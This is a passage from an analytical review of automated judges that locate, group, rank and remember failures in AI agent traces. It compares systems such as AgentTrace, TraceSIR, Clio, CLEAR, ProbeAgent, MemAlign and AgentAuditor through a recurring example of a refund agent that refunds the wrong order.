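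*DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, even though their errors were planted. A high score there is therefore weaker evidence that a judge can diagnose real failures than a similar score on natural failures would be, although the benchmark's labels are more certain.

### Building a judge for each trace

*AutoJudge* divides the work by kind of problem. A planning model uses the trace, a failure taxonomy and the required output format to write a set of specialized judges. For the refund run, one judge might check whether the agent used tools correctly and another whether it followed the shop's policy. A final judge combines their findings. Other models do most of the reading, which reduces the cost.

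For long traces, the judges can work from a summary and open individual steps of the original when they need more detail. For example, a summary might include that the agent "looked up the customer's order" but leave out which order. In the AutoJudge experiments, the system matched or beat existing judges with fixed designs on several benchmarks. It also worked with different failure taxonomies without retraining, so a team with its own list of errors would not have to design a new judge by hand.

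### Compressing the trace

*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the log of a run before looking for errors. It first converts the log into a table with one row for each round of the agent's work and columns for the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. A model then condenses any entry longer than 100 words or 1,000 characters, keeping the events in order. A second model diagnoses each run from the condensed table, and a third combines the diagnoses into a report on many runs.

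Yang and colleagues tested TraceSIR on 150 failed runs in web research, customer service and coding. Experts scored each report out of 100 without knowing which system had written it. TraceSIR's reports averaged 9.7 points higher than those by Claude Code, a general coding assistant using the same underlying model. The difference ranged from 3 to 15 points.

These ratings measure the quality of the reports, and the experiment did not test whether TraceSIR named the right step more often. The average also rests on only six pairs of reports, because each system wrote one report per field with each of two models. Yang and colleagues did not test the system without compression, so the improvement could come from dividing the analysis among several models instead.

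Compression can also drop details the judge needs, a risk that better reports would not reveal. If the order lookup in the refund run returned several pages of data, the model might keep the customer's name and drop the item descriptions. The judge then could not tell that the agent had picked the lamp. AutoJudge reduces this risk by letting its judges return to the original steps.

### Checking steps against constraints

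According to *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the diagnostic system AgentRx (2026) first flags each step that violates an explicit constraint from the task or from a tool's specification. A language model then considers these violations when picking the critical error, so it doesn't have to search the whole trace unaided.

How much this helps depends on the constraints. A tool specification might require a refund to have a valid order number, but the lamp's order number is valid. To catch the mistake, the system would need a constraint based on the customer's request, such as requiring the refunded item to match the one she complained about. Generating that constraint takes much the same insight as noticing the error.

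AgentRx also includes 115 failed runs labeled by hand, covering structured tool use, incident management, and open-ended work with websites and files. As in Who&When, every run is already known to have failed. Madvil and colleagues point out that such methods look for the most suspicious step and can miss other errors in the same run.

### Working back from the symptom

AgentTrace dispenses with the language model during diagnosis. Wang (2026), in *AGENTTRACE*, represents a run as a graph with a node for each action. Links connect consecutive actions by the same agent, messages between agents, and actions that produce data to the actions that use it. Starting from the step where the failure became visible, the program follows the links backward and collects every earlier step that could have contributed. It then ranks these candidates:

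```
score = 0.70 · position + 0.20 · structure + 0.05 · content
        + 0.03 · flow + 0.02 · confidence
```

"Position" covers where a step comes in the run and how far it is from the visible failure. "Structure" covers how the step connects to other steps. "Content" includes simple clues such as the word "error". "Flow" covers handovers between agents, and "confidence" covers signs of doubt in the agent's wording.

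AgentTrace's top-ranked step was the true cause in 94.9% of 550 cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the full trace. It took 0.12 seconds per case, while GPT-4 took 8.3 seconds.

All 550 cases are synthetic. Wang generated traces of 8 to 15 steps from templates, planted one bug in each and confirmed that removing it prevented the failure. The generator placed 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3 and only 10% at step 7 or later. Wang chose the weights using 50 further cases. Position alone was enough to find the cause 87.3% of the time, so the program may have learned where this generator tends to put bugs. Wang replies that early decisions in deployed systems often shape everything that follows. That is plausible, but the experiment does not show that they do so to the same degree.

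On real traces, a step's position is much less informative. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the best simple rule for TRAIL, always picking the middle step, scored only 10% on the GAIA traces and 3% on the SWE-bench traces. A GPT-4o judge that saw only each step's name, status and attributes never picked the exact step, and came within two steps of it on 18% of traces. These results suggest that a judge of real runs will usually have to read what the agent wrote and what its tools returned, though they do not test AgentTrace itself.

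GPT-4's mistakes in Wang's experiment are informative even though the cases were artificial. It chose the wrong step 173 times, and in 82 of those cases (47.4%) it chose the step where the failure appeared instead of the one that caused it. In one case, a coding agent typed a single equals sign where it needed two, the program crashed two steps later during testing, and GPT-4 chose the testing step. The prompt had already identified the failing step and asked for the earliest step that led to it, so in these 82 cases GPT-4 only repeated the step given in the prompt.

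GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may make this mistake less often. AgentTrace avoids much of it by searching backward from the point where the failure appeared, but it can't start without being given that point. In the refund run, every step seemed to succeed, so a person or another judge would first have to notice that the refund was for the wrong order.

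## Grouping errors and ranking them by severity

Suppose a judge finds that a refund agent picked the wrong order in 40 runs. If the judge reports these errors as one group with a clear name and a count, an engineer can compare that group with others and decide which to fix first.

A system can form such groups by assigning each error to a type on a fixed list, or by grouping errors with similar descriptions. Either way, it has to define what counts as one error. In the kettle run, the lamp's order number appears at steps 4 and 7, and perhaps in the confirmation email. *TRAJDEBUG* has a model merge such repeats into one error when they carry the same wrong content, so that a long run doesn't inflate the count. In TraceSIR, Yang and colleagues reduce each failed run to one label. This gives a simple percentage of runs for each type of error, but leaves any second, unrelated error in the same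 run out of the totals.

### Fixed lists of error types

Patronus AI sorted Percival's 20 error types into three families:

| Family | Error types |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | invented content; invented tool results or capabilities; irrelevant information retrieved; misread tool output; misunderstood task; wrong choice of tool; malformed output; ignored instructions |
| System execution | wrongly declared tool; missing keys or permissions; exceeded quota; failed login; failed service; missing resource; exhausted memory or disk; timeout |
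| Planning and coordination | lost context; needless or repeated use of a resource; departure from the plan; task given to the wrong sub-agent |

Many system execution errors come with a status code, such as HTTP 429 for an exceeded quota, so ordinary code can sort them. Sorting reasoning errors takes judgment, and their types overlap. A judge could defend labeling the lamp refund "misunderstood task", "ignored instructions", "lost context" or "misread tool output", so two judges could agree on what happened and still classify it differently.

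The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later papers reuse, lists 14 types of failure. They cover badly specified or disobeyed tasks, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. Six experts developed the list from traces of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They labeled traces, compared labels, and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who didn't help write the definitions might agree less.

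According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), an LLM labeler then matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The paper applies MAST to a different set of agents and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main error in each failed run. These are good results for a list that somebody else wrote. But several of the 14 types can occur only when agents communicate with each other, so they would never occur in a product with a single agent, like the refund assistant.

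No list of error categories has become standard. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gathered more than 60 named categories from 27 papers and merged them into six, but acknowledged that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* found no single list that covered tools, memory, communication between agents and security.

### Where fixed lists fail

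With a fixed set of categories, an error that nobody foresaw usually ends up in the broadest one. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories, and 264 of them were labeled "incomplete". That category included agents that planned an action but never carried it out and agents that did all the work but stopped before saving the file. These failures need different fixes, which the label doesn't show.

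A type can also depend on information that the judge does not have. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares rule-based labels for seven failure types with the choices of three LLM labelers on 150 failed runs. The rules assigned 45 of the runs to two types that the labelers never chose. Both types relied on technical flags that the labelers could not see. On the other five types, the rules matched the majority of the labelers 77% of the time, so the paper uses its labels only to compare overall distributions, not to interpret single runs. Even with identical inputs and definitions, LLM judges in *MAESTRO* (2026) disagreed about fine-grained types.

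A list built from a small sample will probably miss the rarer error types. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests this on 3,211 failed runs, with 26 error types grouped under 17 broad headings. A random sample of 50 failed runs contained every heading but only 81% of the specific types, and reaching 99% took about 2,000 runs. Misread tool output was among the last types to appear. The 100 traces that Husain and Shankar recommend reading should therefore reveal the broad headings, but not all the specific types.

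### Letting groups emerge

Anthropic's Clio is a well-documented example of the alternative, although its creators built it to study what people use an AI assistant for, not to find errors. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, a model first summarizes each conversation, for instance by topic. The system converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard method that looks for k groups that minimize

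```
Σ_i ‖ e_i − m_c(i) ‖²
```

Here e_i is the embedding of summary i, and m_c(i) is the average embedding of its group. A model reads samples from each group and writes a name and description for it. Clio then sorts the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When the method is used on errors, the groups depend heavily on what text is embedded. *ProbeLLM* (2026) notes that embedding only the user's request groups failures by subject. For the refund agent, that would put every kettle complaint together, whether the agent picked the wrong order, refunded the wrong amount or forgot the email. *ProbeLLM* therefore adds a description of the error to the request before embedding it.

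Someone also has to choose k, the number of groups. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses 16 groups for 700 failure descriptions because that was the smallest number at which every group had a dominant kind of task. This rule is reasonable, but it sorts failures by task as much as by cause. The instructions for the model that named the groups banned generic words such as "verify", "communicate" and "format", because a group called "verification problems" would be little more useful than the "incomplete" category.

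One of the two versions of IBM's *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use embeddings. A judge first critiques and scores each output. A model then shortens the critiques, reads them in batches, proposes recurring issues and merges duplicates. It matches every critique to the issues on the final list, which gives each issue a frequency. One output can have several issues.

The lists can still contain near duplicates. On a set of technical support questions, CLEAR reported that 36.3% of one model's answers omitted necessary details or steps and that 31.2% lacked specificity and completeness. These are probably much the same problem, so adding the two figures would count many answers twice. The errors found also depended on the judge's prompt. With a prompt written for the task, the judge found more unsupported claims, while with a general prompt it found answers that ended abruptly.

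### Emergent groups on agent traces

*Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) extended CLEAR to agents. A judge critiques every model call and each whole trace, and CLEAR then looks for issues across the system and within each component. Without instructions about shopping or coding, it found shopping agents that checked out with leftover items in the cart and coding agents that produced patches in an unusable format. A judge using a general list of error types, like Percival's, would probably have labelled the leftover items something like "lost context".

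Two judges described different problems in the same traces. GPT-5 wrote long, specific descriptions of faulty logic and missing checks. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote descriptions half as long, mostly about inefficiency and misused tools. A team that switched judges could see its list of problems change even if its agent stayed the same.

To compare the issues with human labels, the IBM researchers matched them to the 12 TRAIL error types that concern reasoning and planning, then checked whether the traces CLEAR had flagged with an issue contained the matching human-labeled error. With each type weighted equally, GPT-5's issues achieved an F1 of 0.459, against 0.199 for a baseline that ignores the trace and always predicts the four most common types. With every label weighted equally, the scores were closer, at 0.497 and 0.459. GPT-5's issues therefore covered rare types better than the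 baseline but were barely better overall. Both of GPT-5's scores include partial matches between an issue and a type, and they fell to 0.368 and 0.467 when only full matches counted.

Huang and colleagues take more care over causes. For each failure, a model describes what the agent did wrong or left out, at what point, under what condition and what would have corrected it. The system embeds this text and links similar failures, asking a model about the doubtful pairs. Links alone are risky because they form chains. A refund to the wrong order resembles a refund of the wrong amount, which resembles a wrong amount in a report, and soon one group contains errors with nothing in common. ProbeAgent therefore splits a group K unless

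```
d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ
```

where d_in is the average similarity between members, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any outsider, and μ is a margin that the user sets. Without this check, 505 groups collapsed into 23, one of which held 650 of the 961 failures.

A system can also split failures into too many groups. On its full set of 1,244 failures, ProbeAgent produced 565 groups, or about two failures per group. The 264 failures in the "incomplete" category were spread over 163 groups. The group descriptions are more informative than the old label, but an engineer then has to sort through 163 small groups. With a much larger margin, only 38 of 665 groups contained more than one failure.

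### Measuring the quality of groups

When researchers know the right groups in advance, they can check whether a system recovers them. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations from a known set of topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Conversations generated to fit a topic are probably tidier than real ones, and errors that share a cause may look less alike than conversations that share a subject.

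Huang and colleagues instead set aside a quarter of the failures before forming groups. A model later matched these failures to the finished group descriptions, and another model call checked whether each failure shared its cause with a member of its assigned group. Excluding failures that matched no description, the two model calls agreed 91.8% of the time with the group-level check and 78.0% without it. In a small human test, two annotators accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions for 30 failures and correctly rejected 83% of similar descriptions from other groups.

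None of these tests measured whether one fix repairs most of the errors in a group, which would be more practical to know because engineers group errors to fix many at once.

### Groups that change over time

A deployed agent produces new traces every day, so the groups need updating. The vendor Latitude assigns each session to the nearest existing group or leaves it unassigned. A separate process later creates groups from the unassigned sessions, merges near-duplicate groups and retires groups that no longer receive new sessions. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) has a model compare each failure with the existing descriptions, then assign it to one, rename one or add a new one.

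This keeps the groups current but makes the counts hard to compare over time. If "refunded the wrong order" had 12 errors last week and the system merges it into "order handling mistakes", which has 60, a chart of that group will appear to show a sudden increase. The same traces may also produce different groups on a second run, since k-means usually starts from random positions and a model may word its descriptions differently.

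One way around this is to derive categories from the observed mistakes and then keep them fixed. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking work, a model described the earliest clear mistake in each failed run. People reviewed clusters of these descriptions and wrote rules for what belonged in each category, and a model then assigned each mistake to a category. This closely resembles the two passes that Husain and Shankar recommend, with a model doing most of the reading. People are still needed to define the categories and occasionally revise them, but counts can be compared between revisions.

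### Severity levels

How often an error occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. CLEAR shows the frequency of each issue, which Yehudai and colleagues suggest also helps users understand severity. In their study, though, some of the 12 practitioners who tried the tool could not tell which errors were most critical, and participants asked for severity labels.

TRAIL's annotators rated each error's impact as low, medium or high. In one coding trace, they rated the impact low when an agent printed the first 20 characters of a list of files instead of the whole list, and high when an agent drew a conclusion about its data without any evidence. Other tools use similar levels, such as AgentFixer's minor, moderate and critical.

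The same type of error can do very different amounts of harm, so giving each type a fixed severity would save effort but misjudge some errors. Deshpande and colleagues warn that failures of outside services can be catastrophic because agents often can't recover from them, yet the annotators rated one call that failed for exceeding its quota as medium. In the MAST labels used by *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), "incorrect verification", which means approving a wrong result, was much more common in failed runs but also appeared in successful ones. When the agent used Gemini 3 Flash, the error appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

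A judge therefore has to rate the severity of each occurrence, and the trace may not contain the information needed to do so. The harm from the lamp refund, for example, depends on the lamp's price and on whether the shop can still cancel the payment. TRAIL provides little evidence of how well judges rate severity, because its three main metrics don't use the impact labels.

### Scores for whole traces

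TRAIL's annotators also scored each trace from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, adherence to instructions and quality of planning, with a written definition for each level. For reliability, an agent that scores 1 "consistently fails" to use the necessary tools, one that scores 3 "sometimes" meets the requirements, and one that scores 5 "consistently" achieves its goals efficiently. These words describe an agent's behavior over many runs, but the annotator is scoring only one. It is hard to choose a level for the refund agent, which used the right tools in the right order but refunded the wrong item.

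The judges' overall scores nevertheless resembled human scores. On the GAIA traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' scores, the highest of any model, but it named both the right span and the right type for only 4.7% of errors.

Both results can hold because they measure different things. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together:

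```
r = Σ (h_i − h̄)(j_i − j̄) / √( Σ (h_i − h̄)² · Σ (j_i − j̄)² )
```

In this formula, h_i is the human score for trace i, j_i is the judge's score, and the bars mark averages. If people score five traces 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a judge scores them 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, the correlation is 0.95. The judge could achieve this by giving lower scores to traces full of retries and apologies, yet identify the wrong step in every one of them, which would make its joint accuracy zero.

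Such a judge might give the refund run a 5 because nothing in it looks like a struggle. A judge can therefore achieve a high correlation across many traces and still tend to miss failures that show no sign of struggle.

The correlations in TRAIL also need caution. For security, every model had a correlation of exactly 1.00, including Llama 4 Scout, which did not locate a single error. This is most likely because nearly every trace received the same security score, in which case the correlation does not measure skill.

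Trace scores can help decide which runs to read first, but how much they help depends on the agent. Yehudai and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's scores separated successful runs from failed ones. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.89 for an agent that operated everyday apps but only 0.55 for an airline customer service agent, the test case closest to the refund assistant. The airline result comes from just 50 runs, but it suggests that someone who reads only a support agent's low-scoring traces could miss failures.

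### Scales or pass and fail

A scale records differences that a pass or fail verdict omits. An agent that refunds the right order but sends a badly formatted email has done better than one that refunds the wrong order, and a team comparing two versions of a prompt would want to see that difference. A scale also lets the team decide later which scores are acceptable.

When a scale has several levels, graders have to agree on every boundary between them instead of only one. TraceSIR has a model score task completion from 0 to 100, and probably no one could explain how a 62 differs from a 65. With pass or fail, the grader only has to decide whether the result was acceptable and can put other details in a written critique, as the expert does in the procedure on hamel.dev.

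An average score can hide how severe an agent's errors are. An agent that scores 5 on 99 runs and 1 on one run averages 4.96, and so does an agent that scores 5 on 96 runs and 4 on four runs. The first agent may have given away a customer's money, while the second may have been slightly slow four times.

For finding errors, a pass-or-fail verdict seems the better choice, with a severity level added only after the judge has found something wrong. Latitude's sample judge prompt, for example, asks for a yes or no on each of seven problems, then for a severity of low, medium or high and a separate confidence score. Keeping severity and confidence separate is sensible because a grave but uncertain finding could otherwise look like a minor one. A team would still need to define each severity level by the consequences of the error. The shop might use "low" when nobody has to do anything, "medium"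 when staff can put the mistake right, and "high" when money or private data has gone to the wrong place.

### Ranking the groups

Suppose the refund agent completes 10,000 runs, and the judge finds 120 low-severity errors (badly formatted emails) and three high-severity ones (refunds for the wrong order). A simple ranking multiplies the number of errors by a weight for their severity:

| Weights (low, high) | 120 low-severity errors | 3 high-severity errors | Ranked first |
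|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 120 | 30 | Formatting |
| 1 and 100 | 120 | 300 | Wrong refunds |

The order changes when the high weight passes 40, because 120 divided by 3 is 40. Choosing a weight therefore means deciding whether one wrong refund is worse than 40 ugly emails. The traces don't contain the answer, so someone at the shop has to decide. If the shop uses a vendor's default weight, the vendor makes that decision without anyone at the shop noticing.

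The ranking also depends on how the system formed the groups. If it splits the formatting errors into ten groups of 12, each group scores only 12, and the three wrong refunds rank first even with a weight of 10. A system that ignores small groups, as Clio does to protect privacy, might drop the refunds.

False alarms and sampling also distort small counts. If one of the three wrong refunds was a false alarm, the group loses a third of its score. And many systems do not read every trace. Latitude's LLM-based checks run on 10% of traces by default to save money. At that rate, the sample has a 73% chance of missing all three wrong refunds but would still include about 12 of the formatting errors. Latitude's free checks cover every trace, but they look for things like empty responses and failed tool calls, and a wrong refund triggers neither.

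A team can avoid part of the problem by reviewing severe errors separately instead of ranking them against minor ones. Latitude recommends automatically sending every high-severity verdict for review and spot-checking 5% to 10% of the rest. If only three traces out of 10,000 are rated high-severity, reading them all takes little time. But if the judge rates a wrong refund as low-severity, reviewers will probably miss it, because they read at most 10% of those traces.

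## Judges that remember human corrections

When a reviewer corrects a judge that passed a wrong refund, the correction is more useful if the judge also applies it to the next trace with the same problem. Patronus AI published no test of how Percival used such feedback, but published results exist for three later designs: MemAlign, AgentAuditor and the judges built for the Workerville benchmark.

### Writing, managing and reading

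Researchers usually divide memory into three operations, which *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) calls writing, management and reading. Writing turns an experience into an entry worth storing. Management maintains the stored entries, for instance by merging duplicates or deleting outdated ones. Reading finds the entries relevant to the current case.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, expresses the three as a loop for agents in general. Adapted to a judge that learns from people, the loop is:

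```
ŷ_t = J(x_t, C, R(M_t, x_t))
M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, ŷ_t, h_t)
```

As in the formula for an ordinary LLM judge, J turns the trace x_t and the context C into a verdict ŷ_t, but it also receives the entries that R reads from the current memory, M_t. If a person then gives feedback, h_t, the function U writes it to memory and tidies the updated memory.

The hardest part is turning cases into rules. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format three times, and a system might infer that the user prefers to put the day first. Most systems do this with crude triggers or periodic summaries, which Du considers fragile and hard to validate. A refund judge could infer a rule so narrow that it almost never applies, such as one about kettles, or so broad that it constantly raises false alarms, such as distrusting every refund to a customer with several orders.

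Memory errors are also hard to notice. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that overwrote a stored fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. Nothing looked wrong at the time, and such a mistake surfaces only when somebody asks about the car. Similarly, a judge that had lost its rule about mixed-up orders would still write fluent verdicts. An engineer reading one could not tell whether the system had never stored the rule, had overwritten it or had failed to retrieve it.

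### How MemAlign stores a correction

MemAlign comes from the data company Databricks and is part of MLflow, an open-source toolkit for developing and monitoring AI applications. It is meant to teach a judge the standards of a particular business. *MemAlign* gives the example of a customer who complains about being charged twice. A judge approves the support bot's reply because it explains the charge and when the refund will arrive, but the company's expert fails it because it is cold and doesn't begin by reassuring the customer.

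Suppose the shop's judge checks whether the agent handled each refund correctly, and it passes the kettle run. A support manager opens the trace, marks it as a failure and comments that the customer complained about the kettle but the agent refunded the lamp. MemAlign can compare the manager's verdict with the judge's only if both are attached to the same trace under the same name. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* recommends collecting at least ten such traces before updating the judge.

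A model then reads the comments and distills general guidelines from them. From this comment, it might write a rule to compare the refunded item with the one in the complaint. The guideline goes into semantic memory. According to MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the software does this by appending the guideline to the judge's instructions, where anyone on the team can read it. The kettle run goes into episodic memory with the manager's verdict.

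The next day, a customer who has bought a toaster and a fan asks for a refund on the toaster. The judge receives its original instructions, every guideline in semantic memory, and the stored cases (five by default) that an embedding model finds most similar to the new one.

The guideline is therefore included in the prompt for every later verdict, while the kettle run is included only if it is among the five closest matches. The search could instead return five toaster complaints that the agent handled well. However, each guideline takes up space in every prompt, even when it is irrelevant, and the number of guidelines can keep growing.

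A team can also undo a correction. If the shop changes its policy, someone marks the outdated traces, and MemAlign removes what it learned from them.

Corrections depend on somebody noticing that a verdict was wrong. The judge passed the kettle run, so a manager who reviewed only flagged runs would have missed the mistake. MLflow advises teams to include at least 30% positive and 30% negative examples in their feedback. For an agent that rarely fails, reviewers would have to read many successful runs to find enough failures, or use another source, such as customer complaints about wrong refunds.

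### Tests of MemAlign

Databricks compared MemAlign with three prompt optimizers, which repeatedly rewrite a judge's instructions and keep the versions that agree best with human labels. One, described in MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer*, uses a model to analyze the judge's past results and propose better wording. In the main tests, every method used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, and learned from up to 50 examples per dataset.

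Averaged over ten grading criteria, MemAlign adapted a judge in about 40 seconds for $0.03, while the optimizers took between 9 and 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. An expert can therefore correct a judge, see the effect and correct it again in one sitting. Searching the stored cases delays each later verdict by 0.8 to 1 second. That hardly matters for a judge that reviews yesterday's refunds, but it might for one that has to approve a payment while the customer waits.

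On examples for which it had already received feedback, MemAlign often exceeded 90% accuracy, while the optimizers tended to level off in the 70s and 80s. MemAlign's episodic memory contains those examples and their correct verdicts, which makes the result less impressive. The result does show that MemAlign retains corrections, which rewriting the instructions doesn't guarantee.

On new examples, which are the better test, MemAlign did better than the optimizers at judging whether answers were correct. It roughly tied with them on faithfulness to a source, safety, preferences between two answers, and narrower criteria such as the use of humor. Its main advantage on new examples is therefore cost and speed.

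Databricks also removed each of the two memories in turn, and performance fell both times. Written comments helped slightly more than labels alone when there were five or fewer examples, and the difference shrank as examples were added. With 50 examples, GPT-4.1-mini caught up with the much stronger GPT-5.2. All three findings come from a single criterion, whether a model had understood industry jargon, so they may not hold for other kinds of judgment. MLflow advertises 30% to 50% fewer false positives and false negatives for judges adjusted to human feedback, but doesn't describe the test behind the figure.

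Most of these datasets contain single answers, such as a reply to a financial question, a medical question with its answer, or a pair of summaries, so they don't test the problems that long traces raise. Five average-length coding traces from TRAIL would together far exceed the context window of any model tested on that benchmark in 2025. A judge of long runs would have to store shortened cases that still include the detail that made each one worth remembering.

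### Nine judges for Genie Code

Databricks also used MemAlign on longer work. Its Genie Code agent writes complete machine learning notebooks, which combine code with results and explanations. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues built nine judges for these notebooks, each scoring one aspect from 1 to 3 (*Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*). Human experts scored 50 notebooks with the same rubrics and gave a short reason for each score.

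The team measured disagreement by mean absolute error, the average distance between the human score h and the judge's score j:

```
MAE = (1/n) · Σ_i |h_i − j_i|
```

Before the correction, the judges were too generous and missed technical flaws, such as a training procedure that ran without problems but made no sense. MemAlign reduced the error significantly on three of the nine aspects:

| Aspect | Before | Guidelines and cases | Guidelines only |
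|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | about 0.27 |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.455 |

A judge that missed the human score by one point on 34 of the 50 notebooks and matched it on the rest would have an error of 0.680. With nine such misses, the error would be 0.180. The engineers divided the notebooks into four parts and always tested the judge on a part whose feedback it had not received, so these results measure its performance on new work.

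The samples were small, though. The rubric for missing data applied only to notebooks whose data had gaps. The reported errors are consistent with 19 notebooks and total errors of nine points before and one point after, or with 38 notebooks and twice those totals.

Of the other six aspects, four started with errors of 0.10 or less and had little room to improve. On a fifth, how well the notebook explored its data, the error rose from 0.407 to 0.537, though this could be due to chance. Human graders also disagreed most on this aspect. When experts give similar notebooks different scores, the memory accumulates contradictory examples.

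The last column of the table shows that the stored cases helped. The engineers had expected them to be useless or even harmful, since the five nearest of so few notebooks might not be similar at all. Without cases, the judge of missing data didn't improve, and the judge of experiment logging, which had nearly agreed with the experts, got much worse, its error rising from 0.062 to 0.396. Nosov and colleagues attribute this to noise from the guidelines. One possible reason is that a rule drawn from a few comments gives little indication of where it stops applying, which an example can show.

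Genie Code's judges still required the team to write all nine rubrics and a set of test tasks before any expert corrected a verdict. The memory then clarified what the rubrics had left vague.

### AgentAuditor: reasons written from human labels

*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) judges whether an agent behaved safely, based on a record of its messages and actions. It needs less input from experts, who only label a run as safe or unsafe, while a model works out the reasons.

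First, a model L reads each record c_i and describes three features in a few words: the scenario s_i, the type of risk r_i and the agent's behavior b_i. For the kettle run these might be "refund request", "financial loss" and "refunded the wrong order". An embedding model then converts the record and each description into a vector:

```
{s_i, r_i, b_i} ← L(c_i)
e(c_i), e(s_i), e(r_i), e(b_i)
```

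The second stage picks a small number of representative records. The system scales each vector to length 1 (marked ê), multiplies it by a weight w and joins the four into one long vector:

```
v_i = [ w_c·ê(c_i), w_s·ê(s_i), w_r·ê(r_i), w_b·ê(b_i) ]
```

A standard procedure first shortens these vectors. A clustering algorithm called FINCH then links each record to its nearest neighbor, and repeatedly links the resulting groups in the same way. This gives several groupings, from many small groups to a few large ones. AgentAuditor uses the grouping whose number of groups is closest to 10% of the number of records, and selects the record nearest the center of each group. It selected 24 of the 564 records in R-Judge, an existing benchmark for judges of agent safety.

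Only these representatives need human labels. The model receives each one with its label and writes out the reasoning that leads to that verdict, which it is told not to question. This preserves the human verdict, but the model may give a different reason for it. If a person labels the kettle run unsafe because of the lamp, the model might instead cite the agent's paying without a manager's approval, and the judge would then learn that mistaken reason from the memory. The comments that experts write for MemAlign reduce this risk.

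In the third stage, the system looks for stored cases that resemble a new record i. It begins with the eight whose content is most similar, then ranks those eight by their features and keeps three:

```
step 1: the 8 cases j with the highest cos(e(c_i), e(c_j))
step 2: the 3 of these with the highest
        w'_s·cos(e(s_i), e(s_j)) + w'_r·cos(e(r_i), e(r_j))
        + w'_b·cos(e(b_i), e(b_j))
```

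The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The judge reads the three cases with their labels and reasoning, and then the new record.

Ranking by behavior could solve the toaster complaints problem, since the description "refunded the wrong order" would match the kettle run better than refunds that merely involve a toaster. But the model has to describe the new run's behavior before judging it. If it misses the mistake and writes "refunded the customer promptly", the search will tend to return examples of good refunds, which would make the judge more confident in the wrong verdict.

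### What the memory added

Luo and colleagues tested AgentAuditor on R-Judge and on a benchmark of their own, ASSEBench. ASSEBench contains 2,293 records that experts labeled as safe or unsafe. In 817 of them the concern is security, meaning deliberate attacks on the agent, and in 1,476 it is safety, meaning harm that the agent causes by its own mistakes. The lamp refund would belong with the second group. The table gives the F1 score, as a percentage, without and with the memory for four of the ten models:

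| Model | R-Judge | ASSEBench security | ASSEBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 82.3 → 96.3 | 67.3 → 93.2 | 61.8 → 91.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 → 94.2 | 62.9 → 88.9 | 77.3 → 86.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8 → 94.7 | 73.0 → 92.6 | 85.5 → 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 → 78.7 | 63.5 → 83.0 | 68.9 → 78.5 |

F1 rose for all ten models on all of these datasets, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current model might start from a higher score and gain less. The records are also short. Those in R-Judge average 2.6 turns and 206 words, a tiny fraction of the length of a production trace.

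The smallest gain in the table, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the safety records, came with a trade-off. Without the memory, the model caught every unsafe run, but only 75% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. With the memory, 84% of the runs it flagged were unsafe, but it missed about 6% of the unsafe runs. A team more worried about missed failures than false alarms might prefer the version without memory.

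Luo and colleagues describe AgentAuditor's accuracy as human-level. They had experts independently judge 50 records from each of six datasets. On R-Judge, the experts averaged 95.7% and AgentAuditor with Gemini scored 96.1%. On ASSEBench's safety records, which are more like the refund case, the experts averaged 94.0% and AgentAuditor scored 90.9%.

Memory also helped the judge match the experts' strictness. Luo and colleagues had the ambiguous safety records labeled by both a strict and a lenient standard. GPT-4.1 alone scored 78.8% against the strict labels and 86.9% against the lenient ones, so its default judgments were closer to the lenient standard. With a memory built from the matching labels, it scored 86.6% and 91.5%. The gap between the strict and lenient scores shrank from 8.1 points to 4.9 without anyone rewriting the judge's instructions.

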